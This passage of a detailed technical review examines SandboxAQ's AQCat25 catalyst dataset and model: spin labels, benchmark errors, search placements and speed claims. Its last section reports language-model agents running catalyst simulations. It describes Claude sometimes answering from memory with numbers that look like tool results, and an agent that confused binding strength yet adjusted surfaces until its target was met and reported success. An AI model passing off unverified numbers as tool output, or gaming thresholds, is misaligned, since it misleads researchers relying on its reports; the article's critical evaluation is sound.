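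### From atoms to energy and forces

AQCat25-EV2 extends EquiformerV2, a network design that Yi-Lun Liao and colleagues published in 2023. It belongs to the same family of message-passing networks as Meta's newer UMA models, according to *Open Molecular Crystals 2025 (OMC25) dataset and models*. Allam and colleagues expected UMA to give better results, but avoided it because of its licence.

EquiformerV2 links each atom in its graph to at most 20 neighbours within 12 Å. It gives each atom a set of numbers that depends on the atom's element. Some of these numbers, called scalar channels, stay the same when the whole structure rotates. Others rotate with the structure and carry information about direction.

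The atoms' numbers then pass through eight blocks. In each, the network combines an atom's numbers with those of its neighbours, weighting the neighbours according to their type, distance and direction. One output layer then turns the scalar channels into an energy, and another produces a force on each atom.

The model predicts the adsorption energy directly, which is convenient for chemists because they don't have to subtract the energy of the clean slab themselves. But the clean slab isn't in the model's input, so the model has to account for it implicitly, and this causes problems with soft materials.

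The separate force output also has a cost. In physics, the force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy:

F = −∂E/∂x

EquiformerV2 predicts forces independently of the energy, which saves time but does not enforce this relation. The model learns only from the training data to keep the two roughly consistent, so a relaxation that follows the forces can slightly raise the predicted energy.

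### Labels for spin and precision

Combining the datasets creates conflicting training examples. OC20 may contain carbon monoxide on cobalt with an energy from spin-free DFT, while AQCat25 contains almost the same structure with a different energy. A network that receives only the atoms as input cannot distinguish the two cases, so it predicts an energy in between.

SandboxAQ's remedy is to attach two yes/no labels to each structure, one for whether the DFT calculation used spin polarization and one for whether it used OC20's coarser settings. The labels enter through Feature-wise Linear Modulation (FiLM), a technique that Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced in 2018. In its general form, FiLM multiplies a network's internal values h by a learned factor γ and adds a learned shift β:

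h′ = γh + β

Allam and colleagues tried the factor γ, saw no measurable benefit and dropped it. With s for the spin label and f for the precision label, that leaves

h′ = h + β(s, f)

The model converts each label into a list of 16 numbers. A small additional network turns the two lists into the shift, which the model adds to the scalar channels of every atom. Two yes/no labels have four combinations, so there are only four possible shifts at each place the model adds one. OC20 corresponds to one combination, the main part of AQCat25 to two, and the spin-polarized set with coarser settings to the fourth. The version SandboxAQ recommends adds a shift at the input and after each of the eight blocks.

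These labels record only how the DFT calculation was done. They omit the size and direction of each atom's spin, so the model cannot distinguish a cobalt slab whose atomic spins all point the same way from one whose spins alternate. *Spin-informed universal graph neural networks for simulating magnetic ordering* (2025) describes this as a general gap in universal potentials, which lack the inputs needed to predict magnetic order. The gap may do little harm for metallic iron, cobalt and nickel, whose ferromagnetic order is well known. It is more of a concern for oxides and for manganese or chromium compounds, whose spins often alternate.

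Users of the downloaded models don't normally set the labels. SandboxAQ's software assumes the finer settings and turns the spin label on when it finds elements that need it. Within AQCat25, the elements determine the spin label in the same way, so it adds no information to the list of atoms. The label becomes useful when training also includes OC20, where the same metals appear with spin off.

### Catastrophic forgetting

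SandboxAQ could have fine-tuned a network already trained on OC20 by continuing its training on AQCat25. Fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network learned before. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* explains one remedy, called replay, which mixes old examples back in while training on new ones.

Allam and colleagues compared these approaches using models with 31 million parameters each. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between predicted and DFT energies, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

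| Training | AQCat25 test, all | Spin on | Spin off | OC20 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC20 only | 1268 | 1205 | 1378 | 301 |
| OC20, then fine-tuned on AQCat25 | 376 | 337 | 419 | 440 |
| OC20, then AQCat25 with 20 million OC20 examples replayed, labels at input | 414 | 328 | 510 | 301 |
| From scratch on AQCat25 only, no labels | 425 | 396 | 457 | 558 |
| From scratch on AQCat25 and 20 million OC20 examples, no labels | 380 | 361 | 402 | 297 |
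| Same, labels at input | 367 | 334 | 403 | 290 |
| Same, labels at input and every block | 349 | 337 | 363 | 290 |

Fine-tuning cut the energy error on AQCat25 by 70% but raised it on OC20 by almost half, from 301 to 440 meV. The force error on OC20 tripled, from 19 to 59 meV/Å. Training from scratch on both datasets with the labels, as in the last row, avoided this loss of accuracy on OC20. It gave the lowest overall AQCat25 error in the table and slightly beat the original model on OC20 energies.

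The clearest evidence for FiLM comes from comparing replay with and without labels. Replaying 20 million OC20 examples without labels raised the force error on AQCat25 from 18.7 to 22.1 meV/Å, because it pulled the network back towards OC20's conventions. Replay with labels lowered the error from 18.3 to 17.2 meV/Å.

In October 2025 SandboxAQ said that the new model handled magnetic systems "without loss of performance for OC20 systems". This is nearly right, since on OC20 the model predicts energies slightly more accurately than the original, but its force errors are about 6% larger (20.5 against 19.3 meV/Å). The comparison uses about 300,000 structures sampled from the OC20 validation data in which both the adsorbate and the catalyst are absent from OC20's training data. Allam and colleagues warn that the errors may not match those on OC20 as a whole.

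Peer review does not seem to have changed these results. SandboxAQ's entry for the journal version has the same abstract as the preprint. The company was still quoting 1268, 349, 301 and 290 meV in August 2026, almost four months after the publication date in that entry.

### What the 1268 figure measures

SandboxAQ presents the drop in error from 1268 to 349 meV as the gain over the model it replaces. The improvement on this test is real, but 1268 meV overstates the error the older model would have in normal use.

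The spacing between atoms in a crystal depends slightly on the DFT settings, so a careful chemist would relax the crystal with OC20's settings before using a model trained on OC20. Allam and colleagues instead gave the older model AQCat25's crystals unchanged, which would be slightly stretched or squeezed compared with crystals relaxed using OC20's settings. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a starting point for further training rather than a measure of what the model can do. The company's August post leaves out this caveat.

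The two figures also seem to come from different mixtures of structures. An overall average must lie between the spin-on and spin-off averages, at a point that depends on the share of each. For the OC20-only model, the spin-on share works out as

(1378 − 1268) / (1378 − 1205) ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives about 53% for the fine-tuned model and a similar figure for the others. Perhaps the researchers left out structures with the six new elements when they scored the older model, as they did in their later test of 109 adsorbate–slab pairs. A different mix of structures would not explain a 900 meV gap, but it means 1268 and 349 meV are not strictly comparable.

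The 1268 figure does not seem to mainly reflect missing magnetism either, since the older model did worse on structures calculated with spin polarization off than on those with it on.

### Organic solids and other materials

That odd result comes partly from solids made entirely of non-metals such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and chlorine, which AQCat25 includes although few chemists would use them as catalysts. Allam and colleagues call these materials organics. On them, the models trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned ones by about 1 eV, so the fine-tuned models' errors must be at least that large.

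The likely cause is the way the model learns adsorption energies. An organic slab is soft and can rearrange a great deal, so the relaxed clean slab whose energy is subtracted may look very different from the slab under the adsorbate, which is the only one the network receives as input. The model's force predictions for organics are not especially bad, which supports this explanation because forces do not depend on the clean-slab reference. The researchers recommend training future models on total energies, which would avoid both the problem and the need to relax every clean slab.

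All the organics were spin-off calculations, so they inflate the errors in the spin-off column of the table. Once the researchers removed them, the models did better with spin off than with spin on, as expected, since most of the training data is spin-off. Metals had the lowest errors among the material types. The models also did better on structures whose elements all appear in OC20 than on those containing an element not in OC20.

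This means that the typical error for a chemist studying metals should be well below 349 meV. It also complicates the choice of model. Adding labels at every block, instead of only at the input, reduced the overall error from 367 to 349 meV. All of that gain came from spin-off structures, while the spin-on error rose slightly, from 334 to 337 meV. The fine-tuned model with replay and labels had a slightly lower spin-on error, 328 meV, and SandboxAQ says it is particularly strong on metal-only systems. A group that downloads the models to study iron alloys should try both.

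Even so, 337 meV is a large error for ranking catalysts. It is an average over every step of the test relaxations, including early ones far from equilibrium, and a few very bad predictions raise it. The 0.12 eV that SandboxAQ advertises comes from the test of 109 pairs, which compares only the lowest energy found for each pair.

### How much comes from spin awareness

AQCat25-EV2 is far more accurate on spin-on structures than the OC20-only model, but the labels account for only a small part of the improvement in energy accuracy. When SandboxAQ trained from scratch on both datasets, adding labels at every block lowered the spin-on error from 361 to 337 meV (7%) and the spin-off error from 402 to 363 meV (10%). Simple fine-tuning without labels also reached 337 meV on spin-on structures.

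Force errors show the same pattern. The labels cut them by about a quarter both with spin on (from 26.9 to 20.1 meV/Å) and with spin off (from 17.8 to 13.4 meV/Å). If the labels mainly helped the network learn about magnetism, the spin-on structures should have improved more. The labels seem to help mostly by keeping two sets of DFT conventions separate, and the model learns about magnetic metals from the spin-polarized data.

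In August SandboxAQ wrote that models with FiLM "consistently outperform" those without it on spin-polarized systems. For forces, this holds in every comparison that Allam and colleagues report. For energies, it does not always hold. In fine-tuned networks, the FiLM labels slightly increased the spin-on error without replay (346 meV with labels, 342 without), made no difference with two million replayed examples (335 in both cases) and reduced it with 20 million (328 with labels, 340 without). Allam and colleagues write that the labels help in "most cases". Differences of a few meV may be due to chance, because the researchers give only one result for each model.

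The best evidence that spin-polarized data matters is the force error of the model trained only on OC20. That error was 131 meV/Å on structures computed with spin polarization and 37 meV/Å on those computed without it. Organics cannot explain this gap, but the mismatched crystal spacings may explain some of it, because spin polarization tends to expand magnetic metals. A cleaner experiment would be to train one network on AQCat25's structures computed with spin and another on the same structures computed without it, then test both against spin-polarized DFT.

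### Switching the spin label

Allam and colleagues also tested how the spin label affects the model's predictions by switching it while keeping the atoms the same. The predicted energy barely changed for non-magnetic materials. It changed a lot for ferromagnetic ones, even those that SandboxAQ had calculated without spin because they contained none of the twelve elements. The model has therefore learned to associate the label with magnetic materials, rather than only memorizing the list of elements.

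It is less certain whether the label shifts the energy correctly. On its download page, SandboxAQ says that for carbon monoxide on cobalt, turning the label off will probably make the binding look stronger. It says this is right because the model "has learned the underlying physics of magnetic systems", and cites Cao and Nørskov's *Spin Effects in Chemisorption and Catalysis* (2023), which found that spin polarization weakens binding on cobalt, iron and nickel.

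In the preprint, turning the label off for ferromagnetic materials calculated with spin raised the predicted energy, which means weaker binding. Turning it on for those calculated without spin lowered the predicted energy. In both cases, spin polarization strengthened the predicted binding, the opposite of its effect in the cobalt example.

Cao and Nørskov's rule and the preprint's result may still be compatible, because the rule is for three metals, while the preprint's test covers many kinds of ferromagnetic materials, including compounds. But the researchers say they need further analysis to show that the model has learned the right physics. They suggest that it may perform badly on magnetic materials with the label off because its training data has too few examples of that combination. This position is more cautious than the one on the company's download page, and it fits the evidence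 better. In ordinary use the software leaves the label on for iron, cobalt and nickel, so chemists can avoid the doubtful setting. They should not treat the difference between the two settings as a measurement of how magnetism affects binding.

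## The developer's test: finding the strongest binding position

The 0.12 eV error that SandboxAQ advertises for AQCat comes from the test closest to how chemists use the product. For each adsorbate and slab, the model has to find the adsorbate's binding energy at the position where it binds most strongly.

### How the test worked

Allam and colleagues assembled 109 adsorbate–slab pairs. The adsorbates were molecules that split apart on surfaces, taken from the same reaction dataset as the transition-state-like structures. They drew the slab materials at random within fixed quotas. There were 46 two-element and 30 three-element intermetallics (alloys whose atoms sit in an ordered pattern), five pure elements, and 28 materials classed as non-metal, which seems to mean compounds such as oxides that contain a non-metal.

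They then put each adsorbate on its slab in 50 placements, using a mode in fairchem, Meta's software. According to its documentation, this mode divides the surface into triangles between atoms and picks random points inside them. It sets the adsorbate's binding atom over each point, rotates the molecule by a random angle about the vertical axis, and tilts it only slightly. A molecule that binds best at a very different tilt has to reach that tilt during the relaxation.

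The researchers relaxed all 5,450 starting structures twice, once with DFT and once with forces from the model. Software discarded any result in which the adsorbate had left the surface, broken apart or sunk into the slab, or in which the surface itself had changed a lot. Such a structure can have a very low energy, but that energy doesn't describe the intact molecule on the intended surface. For example, a nitrogen molecule that splits into two atoms on iron would seem to bind far too strongly.

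From what was left, they took the lowest DFT energy and the lowest energy predicted by the model:

error = | min E_model − min E_DFT |

An error of 0.1 eV or less counted as a success. The model's minimum and the DFT minimum can come from different placements, and the researchers didn't run DFT on the model's final structures. A model could therefore succeed by assigning roughly the right energy to the wrong position. It could also fail unfairly by finding a position that actually binds more strongly than any found by the 50 DFT relaxations.

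### The results

AQCat25-EV2 succeeded on 69.9% of systems, with a mean absolute error of 0.12 eV, according to SandboxAQ's August post. The model trained only on OC20 succeeded on 48.2%, with an error of 0.28 eV. A model fine-tuned on AQCat25 scored between the two.

The 69.9% can't be out of all 109 pairs, since 76 successes would give 69.7% and 77 would give 70.6%. Some pairs must have been left out, perhaps because none of their structures passed the filters. For the OC20-only model, Allam and colleagues also left out systems containing the six new elements, because they expected it to do badly on them. Both percentages would fit 83 pairs, with 58 and 40 successes, which would mean the two models were tested on the same systems. But 69.9% would also fit 93 or 103 pairs.

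With so few pairs, the 69.9% could be off by about 10 percentage points either way from chance alone. The gap of almost 22 points between the models is probably not due to chance. It may still overstate the improvement, because the older model was again given crystals relaxed at AQCat25's settings. Allam and colleagues mention that an EquiformerV2 model of unstated size scored 60.8% on a similar test from Meta, on which the newer UMA models scored 68% to 74%.

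In April SandboxAQ described its errors on this task as "competitive or better" compared with those of earlier leading models. The preprint compares them with the 0.17 eV error of a 2023 model, but that model was tested on Meta's set of surfaces, which were computed without spin polarization. Meta's test also counted a result as a success only if a DFT calculation on the model's final structure agreed with the model's energy. So the comparison doesn't establish which model is better.

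Allam and colleagues don't state how many of the 109 systems are magnetic. They split the results by whether DFT used spin polarization and report no strong discrepancies between the groups. That is mildly reassuring, but with about 50 systems in each group, a difference of 15 points could easily be chance. The spin-on group may also include non-magnetic metals such as copper, and the set contains only five pure elements. The test therefore gives little direct evidence about iron, cobalt and nickel, the metals on which SandboxAQ bases its case for the product.

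The model may also have been trained on some of the materials. The researchers drew them from the same crystal database as the rest of AQCat25 and don't mention excluding those used in training. The result is a fair guide to screening known types of alloy, but a weaker one for unusual compounds.

### Why the error is smaller than 349 meV

The 349 meV error is an average over every step of the test relaxations, including those of the organic solids that the model handles badly. All of those systems have an adsorbate or a material that was absent from training.

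The 109-pair test uses one energy per pair, taken after relaxation. The filters remove badly distorted surfaces, whose adsorption energies are hardest to learn, and seven in ten of the materials are intermetallics, which the model handles better. Because the test uses only the lowest energy, choosing the wrong position can also add little error. If the two best positions on a slab are at −0.80 and −0.78 eV, a model that picks the wrong one but gets its energy right is off by only 0.02 eV.

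For a chemist who is screening alloys, 0.12 eV is the more relevant figure, as long as the search is as thorough as it was in the test. But the error is far from uniform. Suppose that the errors of the successful 69.9% were spread evenly between zero and 0.1 eV, so that they averaged 0.05 eV. The average error for the other 30.1% would then be

(0.12 − 0.699 × 0.05) / 0.301 ≈ 0.28 eV

A screen of 1,000 surfaces would contain about 300 such misses, and nothing in the predicted energies would show which ones they were.

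### From an energy error to a reaction rate

If an error ΔE in the adsorption energy shifts a reaction barrier by the same amount, the predicted rate is wrong by a factor of

exp(ΔE / kT)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. For 0.12 eV, the factor is about 100 at 300 K, close to room temperature, and about 7 at 700 K, in the range where ammonia plants run. For the older model's 0.28 eV, it is about 50,000 at 300 K and 100 at 700 K.

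Usually only part of the error carries over to the activation barrier. If half of it does, an error of 0.12 eV changes the predicted rate about tenfold at 300 K and less than threefold at 700 K. AQCat's energies alone are therefore not accurate enough to predict how fast a catalyst will work at room temperature.

### Ranking

For a screen, ranking the candidates correctly matters more than predicting their exact rates, and an error shared by all the candidates doesn't change their ranking by binding strength. If the model underestimates every surface's binding strength by 0.1 eV, the strongest binder still ranks first.

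But the best catalyst is usually the one nearest the peak of the volcano, not the strongest binder, and a shared error can change which candidate looks nearest. Suppose the peak is at −0.60 eV, and two alloys bind at −0.50 and −0.75 eV. The first alloy is closer to the peak. If the model predicts both energies 0.1 eV too high, at −0.40 and −0.65 eV, the second alloy looks closer. A chemist can cancel the shared error by also running a well-known catalyst through AQCat and comparing the candidates with that result.

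Errors that differ from one surface to the next don't cancel. If they were independent and followed a bell curve with an average size of 0.12 eV, the model would put two surfaces in the wrong order about 32% of the time when their true energies were 0.1 eV apart, 8% when they were 0.3 eV apart, and 1% when they were 0.5 eV apart. So AQCat should be good at discarding the clearly unsuitable half of a list, but much less reliable for choosing among the top few candidates.

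Allam and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of error, so the shared portion of the 0.12 eV is unknown. The 109 pairs of assorted molecules and materials are also poorly suited to separating them. A better test for this purpose would put one adsorbate on a few dozen related alloys and compare the model's ranking with DFT's.

### Fifty placements in the test, five in the service

In SandboxAQ's worked example for the hosted tool, the server "evaluates 5 placements and returns the global minimum". It returns the lowest of the five, which may not be the global minimum. SandboxAQ nevertheless quotes the 0.12 eV error for the hosted tool and gives no separate error for a search with five placements. It calls the tool a "fully automated dense adsorption workflow". The researchers used "dense" for their set with 50 placements per pair, while SandboxAQ also uses the word to define its billing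 unit.

A simple calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose that each random placement has a probability p of relaxing into the best position. Then n independent placements all miss it with probability

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one placement finds the best position | All 5 miss | All 50 miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 8% |
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 17% | Almost never |

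If each placement had a 10% chance of finding the strongest binding position, it would take 29 placements to have a 95% chance of finding it. These probabilities are made up, and missing the strongest position may matter little if the second-best is almost as good.

The calculation also assumes random placement, and SandboxAQ doesn't explain how the service chooses its five placements. The software might start from the standard on-top, bridge and hollow sites, as one of fairchem's other modes does. The (111) surface of a pure metal such as nickel has only four distinct sites of these types, so five well-chosen placements might be enough for a small molecule. An alloy has more, because a hollow between two cobalt atoms and a nickel atom differs from one between three nickel atoms. Larger molecules also have more orientations to try.

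With the same model, using fewer placements can only make binding look weaker or leave it unchanged. If the five are among the 50, then

min(E₁, …, E₅) ≥ min(E₁, …, E₅₀)

because the lowest value in part of a list can't be below the lowest value in the whole list. Compared with DFT, the answer can still be too strong if the model underestimates the energy of one of the five.

The loss also varies from surface to surface, so it doesn't cancel out when surfaces are ranked. The search is more likely to miss a better position on a complicated alloy than on a simple metal, so the alloy's binding will tend to look weaker than it is. An alloy that binds nitrogen too strongly could therefore look ideal.

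Submitting the same request twice would be a cheap way to check whether the service draws new placements each time. If the energies differ slightly, it probably does, and ten calls would give something like the 50-placement search for $10. If the energies are identical, repeating the call is probably a waste of money.

### Rechecking the best candidates with DFT

AdsorbML, a method from 2023, uses a machine-learned potential to relax many placements and rank them by energy. It then recalculates the energies of the few best structures with DFT, without moving the atoms, and takes the lowest DFT energy as the result. *Catalyst-Agent* (Chandrasekhar, Ock and Barati Farimani, 2026) cites 87.36% agreement with full DFT calculations for AdsorbML, at a 2,000-fold speedup.

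That result came from rechecking the best three structures for each pair with DFT. Without DFT for the final energy, the same potential had a success rate of only 56.5%, the figure Allam and colleagues quote for the best model of the time. The improvement suggests that the potential was better at finding good structures than at predicting their exact energies.

A recheck takes little computing compared with a full DFT search. AQCat25's relaxations averaged about 280 DFT steps, so three single-point calculations take roughly 1% of the computing needed to relax one placement with DFT. To compare different surfaces, though, the chemist also needs the DFT energy of each relaxed clean slab, which takes much more computing. Allam and colleagues estimate that if they had computed only 41 steps for each adsorbate-covered slab, relaxing the clean slabs would have taken 75% of the computing.

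Rechecking is still normal with newer models. The code in fairchem's *AdsorbML Tutorial* prepares DFT input files for the five lowest-energy structures. Chandrasekhar and colleagues had a language model run AdsorbML with one of Meta's UMA models, and checked representative candidates with DFT single points. The tutorial's default DFT settings need to be changed for an iron surface, because they match OC20's and so leave out spin polarization.

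AQCat's hosted workflow has no DFT step, so users have to do the DFT recheck themselves, which requires the final atomic positions. According to SandboxAQ's listing, the AWS version, which runs in the customer's own account, returns the final structure with the result. For the Claude version, SandboxAQ lists energies, convergence flags and unspecified metadata. A group that plans to verify its best candidates should find out whether that metadata includes the structure before paying for a large screen.

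### The 20,000-fold speed claim

AdsorbML's speedup factor of 2,000 compares the number of DFT cycles in the hybrid method with the number in a DFT search of about 100 placements per pair, and excludes the potential's own running time. SandboxAQ does not define a baseline for its factor of 20,000 anywhere it uses the figure, and the preprint contains no speed measurement.

The number is also older than the hosted product. Quantum Zeitgeist's *SandboxAQ Releases 11‑Million‑Point AQCat25, Enabling Catalyst Design*, a report on the original dataset, gives it as the speedup that models trained on the data could reach over "physics-based methods", so it seems to predate the release of the trained models. By June, SandboxAQ (2026) was saying that the models delivered results up to 20,000 times faster than "first-principles simulation", "without sacrificing accuracy". In its release on the Commerce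 Department award, SandboxAQ dropped the "up to" and compared the models with "traditional methods". The AWS listing names the machines on which customers can run the model but gives no timings.

The dataset itself allows a rough check. SandboxAQ spent about 400,000 GPU-hours on 13.5 million single points, an average of 107 seconds each:

400,000 × 3,600 / 13,500,000 ≈ 107

At that rate, a typical relaxation of 280 steps takes a little over eight GPU-hours. Running it 20,000 times faster would take 1.5 seconds, or about 5 milliseconds a step. In the log from Meta's tutorial, a small UMA model relaxing one structure at a time on a GPU takes about 0.5 seconds a step, only about 210 times faster than the DFT average. That log is a demonstration with a different model, and a GPU that handles many structures at once can take far less time per structure. The speedup would also be larger against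 a slower baseline. A DFT relaxation can take a day on ordinary processors, and a day divided by 20,000 is 4.3 seconds, which fits the "seconds instead of days" on SandboxAQ's product page.

So a 20,000-fold speedup is plausible as a best case, but a user of the hosted service should expect less. DFT would need about 42 GPU-hours to relax five placements. If AQCat takes one minute, it is about 2,500 times faster, and if it takes five minutes, about 500 times. Comparing the service's five placements with a DFT search of 50 would make both figures ten times larger, but only because the service would be relaxing a tenth as many placements. SandboxAQ's *LQM's for Material Discovery* says "thousands of times faster", which is closer to what these numbers support.

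## Studies of language models that run catalyst simulations

AQCat's plain-English interface works only if Claude sends the right request. Sometimes Claude skips the tool and answers from its own knowledge. The chemist then gets a number that could come from any paper in Claude's training data, perhaps one that used a different functional or reference gas, and that number can look just like an AQCat result.

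### When Claude doesn't call the tool

The problem is worst in Claude Science, the application that SandboxAQ chose for its August launch. SandboxAQ's *Platform Compatibility* rates Claude Desktop, claude.ai and Claude Code as fully validated, but Claude Science as only partial, because calls to AQCat there "succeed some of the time but cannot be relied on". Yet a table on the same page marks AQCat as validated in Claude Science instead of using its separate symbol for tools that run unreliably. The page also describes the calls as reliable in Google's Antigravity, while SandboxAQ's setup guide describes them as inconsistent there.

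SandboxAQ gives no failure rate, but even rare failures would matter in a long ranking. If Claude called the tool 95% of the time, the chance of at least one missed call in a list of 20 surfaces would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and one number from memory could put the wrong surface at the top.

The main way to make Claude call AQCat more consistently is to turn off "Lazy load tools". With that setting on, Claude has to guess that it needs AQCat before it receives the tool's full description, and SandboxAQ says this guess is as unpredictable as the decision to call the tool. Users can also name AQCat and give the parameters up front, and mention SandboxAQ's server if several are connected. If Claude still answers by itself, SandboxAQ suggests telling it to call the tool with those parameters. The company says these steps make calls "substantially more consistent", but Claude may still sometimes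 fail to call the tool.

Users who know to look can fairly easily tell when Claude has reported an energy without calling AQCat. By default, Claude asks permission before each call, so an energy reported without a permission request did not come from AQCat. Users who have switched to "Always Allow" have to check the conversation for the call and for the convergence flags that come back with a real result. SandboxAQ will also supply usage logs on request, with the time and computing duration, though it offers them for checking bills.

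### "Which surface binds hydrogen best?"

SandboxAQ advises users to ask narrow questions, but one of its own examples, "Which platinum surface facet binds hydrogen most weakly?", leaves Claude to choose which facets to try. With "Which surface binds hydrogen best?", Claude has to choose the material too. Claude also has to decide whether "hydrogen" means an H₂ molecule or a single hydrogen atom, whose binding is usually what matters in catalysis.

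"Best" is the hardest word to interpret. *Adsorb-Agent* (Ock, Meda and colleagues, 2024) gives predicted energies for a hydrogen atom on the (111) facets of four alloys, and these show how much the interpretation matters. With the usual correction for vibration and entropy, the volcano plot for making hydrogen gas from water peaks at an adsorption energy of about −0.24 eV.

| Surface | Adsorption energy (eV) | Distance from −0.24 eV |
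|---|---|---|
| Mo₃Pd | −0.94 | 0.70 |
| Ru₃Mo | −0.59 | 0.35 |
| CuPd₃ | −0.40 | 0.16 |
| Cu₃Ag | −0.07 | 0.17 |

If "best" means binding hydrogen most strongly, Mo₃Pd is best, but it is the worst of the four for making hydrogen. For that reaction, CuPd₃ and Cu₃Ag are effectively tied, because the gap between them is far smaller than AQCat's advertised error of 0.12 eV. For turning carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, hydrogen should bind weakly so that it doesn't compete, and Cu₃Ag ranks first.

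SandboxAQ's example prompt for hydrogen avoids most of the ambiguity. The user asks for atomic hydrogen on iron (100), (110) and (111), with one call per facet, and asks which facet binds it most strongly. But the prompt introduces this as a hydrogen evolution question, so a novice could easily assume the strongest binder is the best catalyst.

### A language model that runs a whole screen

The closest published parallel to AQCat on Claude is Catalyst-Agent, which Chandrasekhar and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and five MCP servers. The agent looks for candidate materials, retrieves their crystal structures, calculates adsorption energies with one of Meta's UMA models, and decides what to try next. The researchers defined the best materials in advance by giving the agent a target range of energies for each reaction. If a material narrowly misses that range, the agent can stretch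 or squeeze its surface, or swap or remove an atom.

They tested it on three reactions, and counted a material as a success if at least one version of it landed in the range:

| Reaction | Agent | Random materials and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen reduction, used in fuel cells | 41% of 82 | 13.3% of 30 |
| Nitrogen reduction, to make ammonia | 33% of 52 | 16.7% of 30 |
| Carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide | 38% of 13 | 0% of 30 |

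The agent clearly beat random choice for oxygen reduction. For nitrogen, the gap could be due to chance because the samples were so small. The carbon dioxide result depended heavily on the researchers, who supplied crystal files from a database of surface reactions and filtered them by hand. When the agent had to find its own candidates without web search, it scored zero out of 30 on that reaction and 36.7% and 33.3% on the other two. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have learned enough chemistry to suggest sensible materials for some reactions.

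These successes are based on predicted energies and don't show that the catalysts work. Some also passed only narrowly. Tl₃La passed the carbon dioxide test after the agent compressed its surface by 5%, which raised the hydrogen energy to 0.3315 eV, just above the 0.33 eV threshold. In₃Y passed by 0.0035 eV after a compression of 8.5%, which would be very hard to produce in a real material. An agent that keeps adjusting a surface until its predicted energy crosses a threshold will sometimes succeed only because of errors in the potential.

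The researchers' DFT check illustrates this risk. They recalculated three candidates, and two still passed. The third, Sn₃Sc, failed because its carbon monoxide energy was −0.848 eV in DFT, just outside the allowed range, instead of the predicted −0.727 eV. The 0.12 eV error happens to equal AQCat's advertised average error.

The agent also confused strong and weak binding. On a cobalt gallium oxide, it found an energy of +1.11 eV for OH (a water molecule minus one hydrogen), slightly above the target range of 0.9 to 1.1 eV. That means the binding was slightly too weak, but the agent described it as too strong and tried to weaken it. It first compressed the surface, which raised the energy further, then stretched it, got 1.06 eV, and reported success. Chandrasekhar and colleagues acknowledge that it got there by tracking the numbers, not by consistent physical reasoning. An expert would notice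 the mistake, but a student relying on the agent's explanation would get the relationship between energy and binding strength backwards.

Catalyst-Agent's first pass used five placements per surface, as AQCat does. The researchers then repeated the search with 30 placements for every shortlisted material. AQCat's users would have to arrange this second search themselves.

### Choosing where to put the molecule

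In Adsorb-Agent, the user names the material, facet and adsorbate, and the language model suggests the type of binding site, the atoms that form the bond, and whether the molecule stands up or lies flat. In response to a second prompt, the language model checks that these choices are consistent. Ordinary software then builds several placements that match the description and relaxes them with an EquiformerV2 model trained on OC20.

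Ock and colleagues ran this agent with GPT-4o three times on each of 20 adsorbate-surface combinations. They compared the results with a conventional search that used the same potential and between 51 and 139 placements. The agent needed about 27% as many placements on average. In 35% of runs, it found an energy at least 0.1 eV lower than the conventional search did, mostly for large molecules on alloys, where a conventional search can easily miss the best position.

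Ock, Meda and colleagues (2025) also report that their system matched or beat the conventional search in 83.7% of runs. This figure may be an error, because the energies they list for every run in the supplement to the journal version give 52 out of 60, or 86.7%.

The same list shows how much the results can vary between repeated runs. For a single hydrogen atom on Mo₃Pd, the simplest possible adsorbate, the three runs gave −0.687, −0.682 and −0.925 eV, against −0.941 eV from the conventional search. For a larger fragment, CH₂CH₂OH, on a copper–gallium alloy, they gave −2.86, −2.99 and −1.16 eV. The worst of those runs used 37 placements and the best used seven, so extra placements don't help much if the language model has chosen the wrong kind of site.

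A lower predicted energy isn't necessarily more accurate either. For acetaldehyde on Al₃Zr, the agent found about −4.6 eV and the conventional search −4.3 eV, while the DFT reference is −3.3 eV. The agent's result was lower but further from the DFT reference, although the DFT search may itself have missed a lower-energy position.

In *AdsMind*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave the language model feedback after each relaxation. Their software reports whether the molecule stayed at the intended kind of site, and the model uses that to plan its next attempt. In tests with four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the model had only one attempt, the molecule slid to a different kind of site in 62% to 77% of valid attempts on alloys and 40% to 80% on single metals. A model that is never given the relaxed structure may go on describing a binding position that the molecule has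 left.

On 62 test cases with each of the four models, feedback raised the success rate from 89.5% to 98.8%. A run counted as a success if it ended with an intact molecule on the surface, whether or not it found the lowest energy. Feedback also lowered the energies by 0.33 eV on average, though the median improvement was only 0.07 eV. Some of the gain surely comes from having several attempts instead of one. On a set of 20 cases, Zhang and colleagues found that removing either the report of where the molecule went or the ban on repeating failed sites made little difference.

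The hosted AQCat tool avoids this kind of error because SandboxAQ's software, not Claude, chooses the placements. This also means that Claude can't use its knowledge of chemistry to improve the search.

### One surface, two signs

Zhang and colleagues also compared published Adsorb-Agent results with their own DFT calculations, and concluded that Adsorb-Agent got the sign of the adsorption energy wrong for OH on platinum (111). Adsorb-Agent gave +0.99 eV, and their DFT gave −2.59 eV. They warn that the comparison mixes different potentials, but the larger problem is probably that the two energies use different reference states.

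Adsorb-Agent's potential uses OC20's reference gases, so its OH energies are relative to water and hydrogen. Zhang and colleagues measure OH against a free OH fragment, which is highly unstable. Making that fragment and half a hydrogen molecule from water takes about 2.9 eV, so changing the reference alone turns +0.99 eV into about −1.9 eV. The choice of functional could account for much of the remaining difference. In Catalyst-Agent, +0.99 eV is the value for platinum, a standard fuel-cell catalyst, and is in the middle of the target range.

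Specialists can read the same number as a sign error in one paper and a mark of quality in another, so a newcomer is unlikely to notice the difference. AQCat25 uses the same reference gases as OC20, so a chemist who asks AQCat about OH on platinum should expect a value near +1 eV. Claude might report this as "does not bind" unless the user asks which reference was used.

### What Claude has done with protein models

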